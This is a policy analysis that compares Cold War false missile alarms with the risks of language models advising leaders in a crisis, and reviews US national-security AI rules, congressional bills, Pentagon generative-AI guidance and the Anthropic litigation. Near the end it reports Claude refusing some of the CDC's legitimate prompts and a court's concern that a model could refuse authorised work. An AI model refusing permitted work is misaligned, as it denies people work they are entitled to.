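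The system already included confirmation by two kinds of sensor, but the new procedure required SAC's duty officer to use it before sending crews to their aircraft. Officers could still take precautions quickly, but anything more serious now depended on a single commander's judgment. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep that judgment separate from control of the response. They argued that deciding whether an attack was under way and deciding how to respond were different tasks, and that both would have to be done under great pressure.

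The new error-checking codes had a narrower purpose than the second sensor. The sender calculates a short code from the contents of a message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed on the way. The check would not catch a false warning from NORAD that arrived unaltered, because the results would still match.

Warning problems continued after these corrections. Bruce Blair, a researcher on nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that the warning failures after 1980 had not led to alerts. According to The IT Law Wiki, GAO found in 1986 that NORAD and the other three command centres still did not process and display warnings identically.

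### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later said that a real first strike would not have begun with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system and that ground radars had detected nothing. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from clouds triggered the warning.

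Much of this account depends on Petrov's own recollections. The public record is far thinner than for the American alarms and contains no Soviet equivalent of the Hart-Goldwater report, so it is hard to say which procedures changed as a result. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, which allowed a few officers in a bunker to start a retaliatory strike if contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding on Soviet territory. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter was largely a response to fears of an American strike on the leadership. It dealt with a different danger from Petrov's false alarm and may have left fewer people in a position to stop a mistake.

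### Did the safeguards work?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, studied the American alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He built on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are bound to happen in complicated systems that leave little time to intervene. Adding a safeguard makes such a system more complicated. A backup can fail in a way that damages what it protects, hide a fault, or make people feel safe enough to take more risks.

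The events of June 1980 fit this argument well. The false missile reports appeared in messages sent only to check that the lines worked. The conference meant to end the confusion led to an aircraft taking off, and the search for the fault caused the next alarm.

Sagan also thought the outcome had depended partly on circumstances. Officers might have launched the bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse. He criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the system's design. The test data that reappeared in March 1980, after Brown's assurance to Carter, supports that criticism. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, had made a similar complaint about false alarms in November 1979, writing of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

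Hart and Goldwater concluded, more reassuringly, that people had recognised the machines' error before anyone did anything irreversible. In their view, starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution, and the country had "in no way" come close to nuclear war. Brown agreed in *False Missile Alerts* (1980), telling Carter that the right people had recognised the false warnings within two or three minutes. GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", which is compatible with the senators' view because a premature alert is still many steps from a launch.

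The record is too short to settle the argument. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats, and none led to a missile attack conference. If each had the same independent chance of going wrong, a perfect record over 147 cases would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 2%. The real chance probably varied, and would have been higher in a crisis, when an attack seemed more plausible. None of the American alarms came during a direct military confrontation with the Soviet Union.

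The defenders were right about these alarms but, as Sagan argued, could not guarantee the outcome of the next one. Brown himself warned Carter that another fault might someday cause a false alert. He also worried that staff who had seen too many false alarms might ignore a real one.

### What carries over to language models

The second sensor is the hardest safeguard to reproduce for language models. An officer who doubted NORAD's screen could check satellite data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. If a model adviser summarises forty intelligence reports on a blockade of Taiwan and concludes that Beijing is bluffing, staff who have the reports and time to read them can check the summary, but no sensor can detect a bluff. A second model may share the first one's errors, so agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a radar.

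The errors in June 1980 were easy to spot because different command posts had different numbers, and one screen showed missiles that had landed without destroying anything. A language model's mistakes are usually more plausible, and if every agency receives the same summary, comparing copies won't reveal them. The November 1979 alarm is a closer comparison, because the simulated attack was realistic enough to mislead NORAD's staff at first. Officers at the other posts caught the error within a minute because they had the sensor data. The equivalent for a language model would be to send the original reports with the summary and link each claim to the passage that supports it.

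The display of outgoing messages would also be easy to copy. An agency whose assessment goes into a model's summary could see the summary before it reaches the leader and object if its dissent had been left out. NORAD had no such display until after June 1980, so its staff did not know what SAC was seeing. Separating tests from live systems also matters, because if an agency stores wargame reports alongside real intelligence, a model that searches both could present an invented troop movement as fact.

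The October 1979 alarm shows how confidence ratings can mislead. Odom heard NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system", but a radar can work properly and still mistake a falling rocket for a missile. Similarly, a language model's test score describes its performance on past questions and does not show that today's answer is right. A leader who hears "high confidence" needs to know whether it refers to the system in general or to the specific warning or answer.

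Hart and Goldwater's advice to separate assessment from response applies to preparing options. If one office uses a model both to judge what the adversary is doing and to draft the reply, a mistake in the judgment will shape the reply. Giving the two jobs to different offices provides a chance to catch the mistake, though a smaller one if both use the same model. The extra review would also take time.

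Warning officers also had practice in judging their equipment, an advantage that users of language models will often lack. They held thousands of routine conferences and soon learned whether a detection was real by whether a missile arrived. An official who relies on a bad summary of Beijing's intentions may not discover the error for years, and if the summary leads to a military response, China's reaction may make the original judgment look correct.

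## The 2024 national security memorandum, its 2026 replacement and Congress

After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the US military could tighten its warning procedures because it already had detailed ones. The government-wide rules for AI in national security lasted less than two years, from 24 October 2024 to 5 June 2026. President Trump replaced them with NSPM-11, which is in force but leaves most of the detail to later documents. Several bills in Congress would set legal limits on military AI, but none had been enacted by the end of November 2026.

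### What the 2024 rules required

Biden's rules came in two documents. NSM-25 required department heads to issue AI guidance to their agencies, and the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the 2024 Framework) contained the working rules. Those rules applied when AI was part of a national security system, which broadly means a computer system that handles classified information or serves a military or intelligence mission. A separate memorandum from the White House budget office covered the government's other uses of AI.

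The Framework listed nine prohibited uses. Most protected individuals. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. Three concerned war and intelligence. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI without a clear warning to readers, or remove human involvement from critical steps of a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. The prohibitions covered using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing these things, so they probably did not cover accidents.

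The Framework also defined a category of high-impact uses, below the prohibited ones. A use was high impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, rights or safety. The Framework's examples included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone. The list was not exhaustive, and agencies had to check every use against the definition.

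Before an agency used high-impact AI, it had to assess the system's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It then had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, train its operators in how it could fail, make clear who was accountable and give staff a way to report unsafe uses. It also had to develop ways to reduce automation bias.

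Each agency needed a chief AI officer and a governance board of senior officials, and had to send the president's national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses. The chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice, but not a prohibition, for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. To do so, the officer had to find in writing that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The national security adviser had to be told of each waiver within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year.

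Agencies had 180 days to begin following the minimum practices. That deadline fell on 22 April 2025, three months into Trump's term, so the practices were in force for little more than a year.

### How far the rules reached a model adviser

Suppose again that China is blockading Taiwan and staff use language models at every step between an intercepted message and the president's desk. The first model ranks intercepts, which determines which messages an analyst opens. But the 2024 Framework's examples did not include this use, and a ranking is hardly the principal basis for a presidential decision.

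The next model drafts the assessment. The Framework required a warning to readers only for analysis based "solely" on AI outputs, so an analyst who rewrote a few sentences of the draft could argue that the rule no longer applied. The Framework was still in force when the CIA announced its AI "coworkers" in April 2026, but analysts would finish what those tools drafted, so the finished work probably fell outside the rule. The AI-generated intelligence report the agency disclosed at the same time may have needed a warning, depending on how much of it people wrote.

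The definition of high impact fits the options memo best. If a president sent warships mainly because of a model's assessment, the output would have been a principal basis for a risky action. But the agency had to classify the tool before anyone used it that way. Since staff use a general drafting assistant mostly for routine work, an agency could reasonably have classed it as low risk before an official used it in a crisis. The rule on casualty estimates was firmer, because it would have applied whenever an option included a strike and a model had estimated the civilian deaths.

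The rules probably did not cover the last summary to reach the president. The Framework named the heads of the main departments, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of other agencies that use AI in national security systems. It did not mention the National Security Council's staff, who combine the agencies' papers.

For a tool that did count as high impact, the requirement for realistic testing would have been the most useful, because models in simulated crises change their advice depending on the language, the deadline and the wording of the prompt. But each agency decided what "realistic" meant. The Framework did not require a second model, an analysis written without AI or a record of dissent. A chief AI officer could also most easily argue during a crisis that a safeguard was impeding critical operations.

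### Agencies as their own supervisors

The main criticism of these arrangements is that agencies policed themselves. The agency that wanted to use a system decided whether it was high impact, wrote the risk assessment and judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks. The independent evaluator could be the chief AI officer, whose duties under the Framework also included removing barriers to the use of AI. The officials responsible for oversight reported to the head of the agency or the principal deputy. The Framework also gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

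The national security adviser received the agencies' inventories and waivers, but is a participant in a crisis and not an auditor. Privacy and civil liberties officers also had to explain the scope of every waiver and the reasons for it in their annual reports, which agencies had to make public as far as classification and the law allowed. For the most secret systems, the public might have learned little beyond the number of waivers. Outsiders can inspect classified systems, although the difficulty of doing so is one defence of self-policing. Senate investigators and the General Accounting Office inspected NORAD's warning system, but only after it had failed.

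The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since given its chief AI officer more power than the Framework allowed. The department's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, covers its intelligence staff and national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer may now waive any requirement, including a prohibition, as long as the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" and objected that the waivers need no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. Waivers under the 2024 Framework expired after a year unless the officer renewed them.

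### What NSPM-11 changed

Trump's replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has four pillars.

- **Adoption.** Agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, build their own where they cannot, and share the results with other agencies where possible.
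- **Assurance.** They must test their systems and make sure these are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No company or adversary may be able to switch off a system that staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

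The four qualities listed under assurance all describe the AI system itself. Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards a set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. A language model could have all four qualities and still mislead a tired official who trusts it too much. The public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the 2024 requirement on automation bias.

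The limit on unapproved changes could help in a crisis, since staff who had tested a model would have more reason to expect the same version to be running. The order to share systems could do harm, and NSPM-11 also directs agencies to set up joint exchanges of data and models, which would make correlated errors more likely. The memorandum calls for buying models from several vendors, but it does not direct staff to compare the models' answers.

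NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This phrase plainly covers the 2024 Framework, which Biden's White House issued to carry out NSM-25, but it is less clear whether it covers agencies' own rules. NSPM-11 directs agencies to update their policies once the new guidance is out, which suggests that some older policies stay in place until then. The DHS directive predates NSPM-11, and the department revised it instead of dropping it. An official may therefore still have to follow a departmental rule even though the government-wide rule behind it has been rescinded.

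| Provision | 2024 Framework (rescinded) | NSPM-11 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including unlabelled analysis based solely on AI and removal of the human from nuclear decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A definition and a list of examples | None in the public text; a governance policy was due on 3 September 2026 |
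| Testing | Realistic tests before any high-impact use | Testing of all systems; standard methods were due on 3 October 2026 |
| Independent evaluation | Required for high-impact uses where practicable | No requirement in the public text |
| Automation bias | Agencies had to develop ways to reduce it | Not mentioned |
| Training | For operators, supervisors and readers of AI output | A curriculum, due on 3 October 2026 |
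| Inventory | Annual, sent to the national security adviser | Reporting rules left to the governance policy |
| Waivers | From minimum practices, for up to a year and renewable | From the order to end contracts with certain companies, for up to a year |
| Oversight | Chief AI officers, governance boards, and privacy and civil liberties officers | Commanders and agency heads |
| Staff who report misuse | Updated whistleblower protections | Not mentioned |
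| Control by suppliers | Not addressed | No power to disable a system or change it without approval |
| Enforcement in court | None | None |

The waiver rules show how priorities have changed. Agencies needed a waiver to skip a safeguard under the Framework, whereas under NSPM-11 they need one to keep working with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. That clause grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

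### The documents still to come

NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to produce a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, a plan for access to computing power and an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A second set of tasks, due within 120 days, by 3 October, included faster procurement, the exchanges of data and models, the training curriculum, standard test methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the memorandum's pillars will probably become requirements in government contracts, so some safeguards may reach a language model used as an adviser through its supplier.

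The governance policy matters most for crisis advice, because it could restore the categories and minimum practices that disappeared with the Framework. The White House budget office and the interagency Committee on National Security Systems have to write it. It is unclear whether they have issued it, and NSPM-11 does not require them to publish it. The policy may appear under another name, since the administration now often calls AI "super intelligence". An immigration agency spokesperson used the term in October when describing the rules that apply to the agency, and General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, used it in November in remarks reported in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The DHS directive, however, still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

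Under NSPM-11, the forthcoming policy should match M-25-21, the budget office's memorandum on civilian AI, as far as is appropriate. The DHS directive also refers to M-25-21 in defining high-impact AI. According to MeriTalk, that definition covers output that is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A national security policy that used this definition would restore a high-impact category but also the old gap, because a model that only helps write the papers is seldom a principal basis for a decision.

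The classified annex makes the current position harder to judge. It may contain limits that the public text lacks, including limits on nuclear uses, or it may contain exceptions. Classified rules could still bind officials, but researchers and most members of Congress could not tell whether agencies followed them.

### Continuity or removal of guardrails

Observers disagree about how much the change of memorandum matters. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued four days after the signing that the administration had removed guardrails and put nothing in their place. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the 2024 Framework set out prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices, whereas NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect civil liberties without saying how. Small Wars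 Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise describes a shift in priority from governance to speed.

Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, sees more continuity than change. He and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, each wrote an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz argues in his that both memorandums keep the most important principle, a human chain of command that answers for how the military uses AI. He thinks an update of the directive on autonomous weapons was coming anyway. He has doubts about implementation, because human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so.

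Nguyen argues that speed and safeguards are compatible. In his reading, the government depends on models it did not build and cannot replace, so it is using contracts and its own testing to make them trustworthy. Biden's approach routed voluntary testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body, while Trump's brings testing inside the national security agencies. This change may make the tests more demanding, but it also lets outsiders see less.

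The administration argues that the 2024 rules slowed agencies down. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet, calls NSM-25 outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. The fact sheet does not identify any mission that the 2024 rules delayed.

Horowitz and EPIC can both be right, because he compares principles and EPIC compares obligations. The texts support EPIC on obligations, since agencies that had to test high-impact systems in realistic conditions and guard against automation bias no longer have those specific duties under any published government-wide rule. For models that advise leaders in a crisis, the loss is smaller than it looks, because the old rules would not have covered much of the drafting and summarising through which a model influences a leader. Horowitz's argument for continuity also depends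 on documents that had not been published when he wrote, and it will be stronger if the governance policy restores minimum practices.

### The bills in Congress

In 2026 Democratic senators introduced several bills on military AI, three of which MeriTalk summarised.

Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, would stop the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch and would require a person to authorise any lethal strike by an autonomous system. Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, from 2 June, would restrict AI in nuclear weapons use, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It would also require senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI.

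Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act on 8 June. It would give a designated commander the final say over force that involves AI-enabled weapons, and would require the Pentagon to review such weapons before fielding them and again after significant changes to the AI. It would also ban profiling people solely for constitutionally protected activities and ban removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both bans resemble prohibitions in the 2024 Framework, which Trump had rescinded three days earlier.

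Gillibrand's bill comes closest to covering models that advise officials, but it would cover them only if a "high-consequence action" includes acting on a model's advice. The other two bills deal mainly with weapons, so they probably wouldn't cover a model whose advice leads officials to send a convoy through a blockade, because the model neither fires a weapon nor selects a target.

The AI rules with the best chance of becoming law are in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The AI rules in that version have bipartisan support, since they largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted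 them into the draft.

The committee would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already uses that phrase without clearly defining it, and the committee tries to define it. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The text would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it omits the ban on nuclear targeting that Gillibrand proposed. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. In the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

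Most of these rules concern weapons, but the repository the committee wants for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses could also help with models that give advice. A shared record of small errors, like the brief one that preceded NORAD's false alarms of June 1980, could help agencies notice that a model had misread the same kind of report twice. The House bill contains a similar program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, so some version has a good chance of surviving the negotiations. Staff would still have to recognize a misleading summary as an incident, which is harder than noticing that a weapon has misfired. A defense act that binds the Pentagon also might not bind the CIA or the White House staff.

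Congress has not finished the act. The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July 2026. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed 50–46 on 14 July because Democrats objected to the level of spending and to Trump's military actions involving Iran. Committee staff began reconciling the two bills in September anyway. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026), the law firm Holland & Knight judged that the act would probably still pass, with a floor vote no earlier than December. AI was not among the major disputes it listed. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise.

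Defense Daily reported that the leaders of the two committees were still working on the final text after Thanksgiving. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January, both bills will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again.

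## Pentagon rules for staff who use generative AI

While Congress negotiates, Pentagon staff follow the department's own rules, which cover everyday use of language models in more detail than NSPM-11 does. Officers may use an approved model for research, summaries and drafts, but they must check its output and are responsible for the finished document. The rules restrict what officers enter into the model more tightly than where they use its output.

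### What an officer may do today

The main approved system is GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial models. It began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

The US Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a January message to all Marines, allows Marines, civilian staff and contractors to use GenAI.mil on government equipment. They may enter controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret), but not classified information, health records or personal data. They must verify any output before using it for official purposes, and the user "is accountable for any products derived from the system".

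An officer planning for a blockade of Taiwan therefore could not paste in a classified intercept about crews loading ammunition. The same officer could ask GenAI.mil about the law of blockades or the capacity of Taiwan's ports, check the answer and copy it into a classified memo. The limit on data protects secrets but does little to keep a model's mistakes out of classified documents. Harmless questions can also create a risk together, because separate unclassified facts can become classified when combined. The *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists this "classification by aggregation" among the department's concerns.

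The classification limit applies only to GenAI.mil, not to all use of models with classified information. The Marine Corps expects GenAI.mil to reach more highly classified networks, though it gives no date. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to put commercial models such as Grok on classified networks too. In a crisis, an officer would probably use a classified system, whose rules may differ from those for GenAI.mil.

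The Marine Corps message does not require users to tell readers that a model helped, although older guidance it cites may require this. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a plain-language guide for Marines, recommends keeping documentation of AI-assisted official products. Those records would help an investigator after a crisis, but a general reading an AI-assisted memo during the crisis would not see them.

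*Generative AI at the DoW*, advice to service members from the law firm Tully Rinckey, warns that anyone who submits a false AI-written document is liable for it, and that entering secrets into the system could lead to punishment under military law. Liability gives the person who signs a document a good reason to check it. That incentive is weaker in a crisis, when a dozen people may contribute to an options memo and the one who used the model may not be the one who signs.

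### From Task Force Lima to the January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon first responded to ChatGPT and similar tools by studying them. In August 2023, the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* set up Task Force Lima to give guidance and make recommendations, but left policy to the offices already responsible for it. DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI* reported that the department issued interim guidance for the whole department that autumn and promised more detail from the task force.

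The Marine Corps still cited the interim guidance as an authority in January 2026. The guidance predates NSM-25 by a year, so the order rescinding NSM-25 "and associated guidance" probably did not affect it.

CDAO later issued a memorandum of guidelines and guardrails, and a toolkit that turned the memorandum into assessments for AI project leaders. This guidance is mainly useful to people building or introducing a system. It is less useful to an officer using a chatbot on a deadline, who needs to know which answers to distrust.

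In its December 2024 final summary, Task Force Lima warned that models invented facts and were hard to explain, and that methods for testing them were limited. It wanted leaders to use models only for suitable tasks, and users to understand the models' limits before using them for anything critical to safety or security. It also recommended placing test teams inside pilot projects and writing guidance in plain language. But much of the summary is about moving faster, with more computing power and quicker security approvals. CDAO recommended closing the task force and dividing its work among existing offices.

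A year later the Pentagon moved from pilots to mass use. On 9 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil to the whole department and suggested using it to write documents and conduct research, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). The department offered free training. A little over a week later, DefenseScoop found that staff had mixed reactions and many questions. Some had never used generative AI and were now being told to use it in their daily work.

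The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January put speed first. It created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The duty to verify a model's output comes from department guidance, so the board could presumably waive it if it decided that checking slowed delivery. The strategy also ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, which became the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.

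### Differences between the services

The services agree that models make mistakes but differ on what staff should do about them. The Marine Corps makes users responsible for verification. The US Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) requires a "robust review process" that "may include" human critical thinking. Read literally, this would let one program check another, though the Army probably did not intend that. Guidance the US Army (2025) issued the following August emphasises protecting records and training staff. It stays in effect until the Army replaces or rescinds it, with a review by 1 October each year.

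The Navy has focused on finding out which tools its people use. A memo of 28 January 2026 gave commands 15 days to report every generative AI capability they had or planned, on classified and unclassified systems, according to ExecutiveGov. CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026) reported that commands also had to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April. The Navy's inventory should also catch ordinary drafting tools, which the 2024 Framework's inventory of high-impact uses was likely to miss.

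The Marine Corps, which is part of the Department of the Navy, had set more permissive rules a week earlier. It too wanted general use to move to GenAI.mil, but it let Marines keep using other approved systems, including the Army's CamoGPT, for their approved purposes. A command that wants to buy or build a new tool needs permission from the deputy commandant for information.

These differences could matter on a joint staff, where officers from several services write one paper. A single platform would make it easier to apply the same rules to everyone, but it would make correlated errors more likely unless staff use the different models it offers.

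### Stricter rules for code than for advice

The Pentagon's most detailed rules for checking AI output apply to software. The Department of War instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September, classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". Programmers must review and test it about as rigorously as human-written code, looking for security holes, logical errors and subtle bugs. If the code changes a function that is critical to security or safety, a person must approve it. The team must also record which models and versions it used.

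| Question | AI-generated code, September 2026 instruction | Documents written with GenAI.mil, Marine Corps message |
|---|---|---|
| How reliable is the output? | Unverified until reviewed | May be inaccurate, biased or incomplete |
| Who checks it? | Reviewers and testers, with human approval of critical changes | The user |
| What should the check cover? | Security, safety, logic, bugs and licences | Left to the user's judgment |
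| Must staff record the model and version? | Yes | No requirement in the message |
| Who answers for the result? | The developers and their team | The user |

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has an equivalent instruction for written assessments or courses of action, and one could exist but be classified. The Marine Corps message is similar in principle, since it also requires output to be checked before anyone trusts it. But it does not require a second reader, and in a crisis the user may have the least time to look for mistakes.

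Part of the software instruction may apply to models that give advice. For each "AI-enabled capability", the instruction requires officials to identify the risks of the particular use, set performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. A planning assistant is software, so these duties arguably apply to it, but they do not apply to the memo it helps to write.

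The rules for code could be only partly applied to written advice. A programmer can test a program by running it, but an officer has no similar way to test a claim that Beijing will back down if a US destroyer approaches. A second person could still check each factual statement against the reporting, look for evidence that the model left out and mark which conclusions are judgments. The instruction requires human approval only for critical changes, and a similar rule could require a second reader only for papers that recommend force or estimate an adversary's intentions.

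### Directive 3000.09 and written advice

The Pentagon's best-known AI rule is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. The department revised it in January 2023, and NSPM-11 required another update by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued that update.

Like most of the AI rules before Congress, the 2023 directive covers weapons but not a model that only writes an assessment. It applies even to weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Its central requirement is human judgment over the use of force, which the Senate committee wants to write into law.

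The military can comply with the directive even when a model's mistake helps start a fight. For example, a model might wrongly conclude that Chinese ships will withdraw, and the president might send a destroyer because of that assessment. If the two sides then start shooting, the military has still complied as long as sailors choose every target and fire every weapon. A model that recommends particular targets is closer to the directive's subject, but a commander still makes a separate decision before a weapon is used. An updated directive could add rules for such models, but rules about weapons would not suit the many papers that never mention a target.

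### Anthropic and the limits set by suppliers

If a government's rules leave gaps, a company might try to fill them by writing limits into its contracts. The Pentagon and Anthropic have been in court since March 2026 over what happened when Anthropic insisted on two such limits. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

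The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The contract allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil that autumn, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance that AI made possible.

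On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

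There are two cases because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, as Lawfare explained. On 27 August Lin held that the designation under one statute was unlawful and that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant.

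Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take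 the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts emphasised different ways a company can control a model. Lin found that once Claude was running on a national security system, Anthropic had no access to it, could not see how the Pentagon used it and had no technical means of enforcing the contract. The appeals court focused on what the company builds into Claude before it is deployed. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a developer that cannot access a deployed model has still trained it to refuse some requests.

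In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners helped to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a crisis could delay urgent work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

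A win for either side would do little to limit models that advise leaders. Anthropic's two restrictions did not cover strategic advice, and its terms already allowed intelligence analysis. The "any lawful use" contract clause matters more, because a supplier that accepts it would find it hard to require, for example, that a person check every assessment before it reaches a leader. Such a requirement would have to come from Congress or government policy, and the January strategy lets a board waive Pentagon policies that slow AI down.

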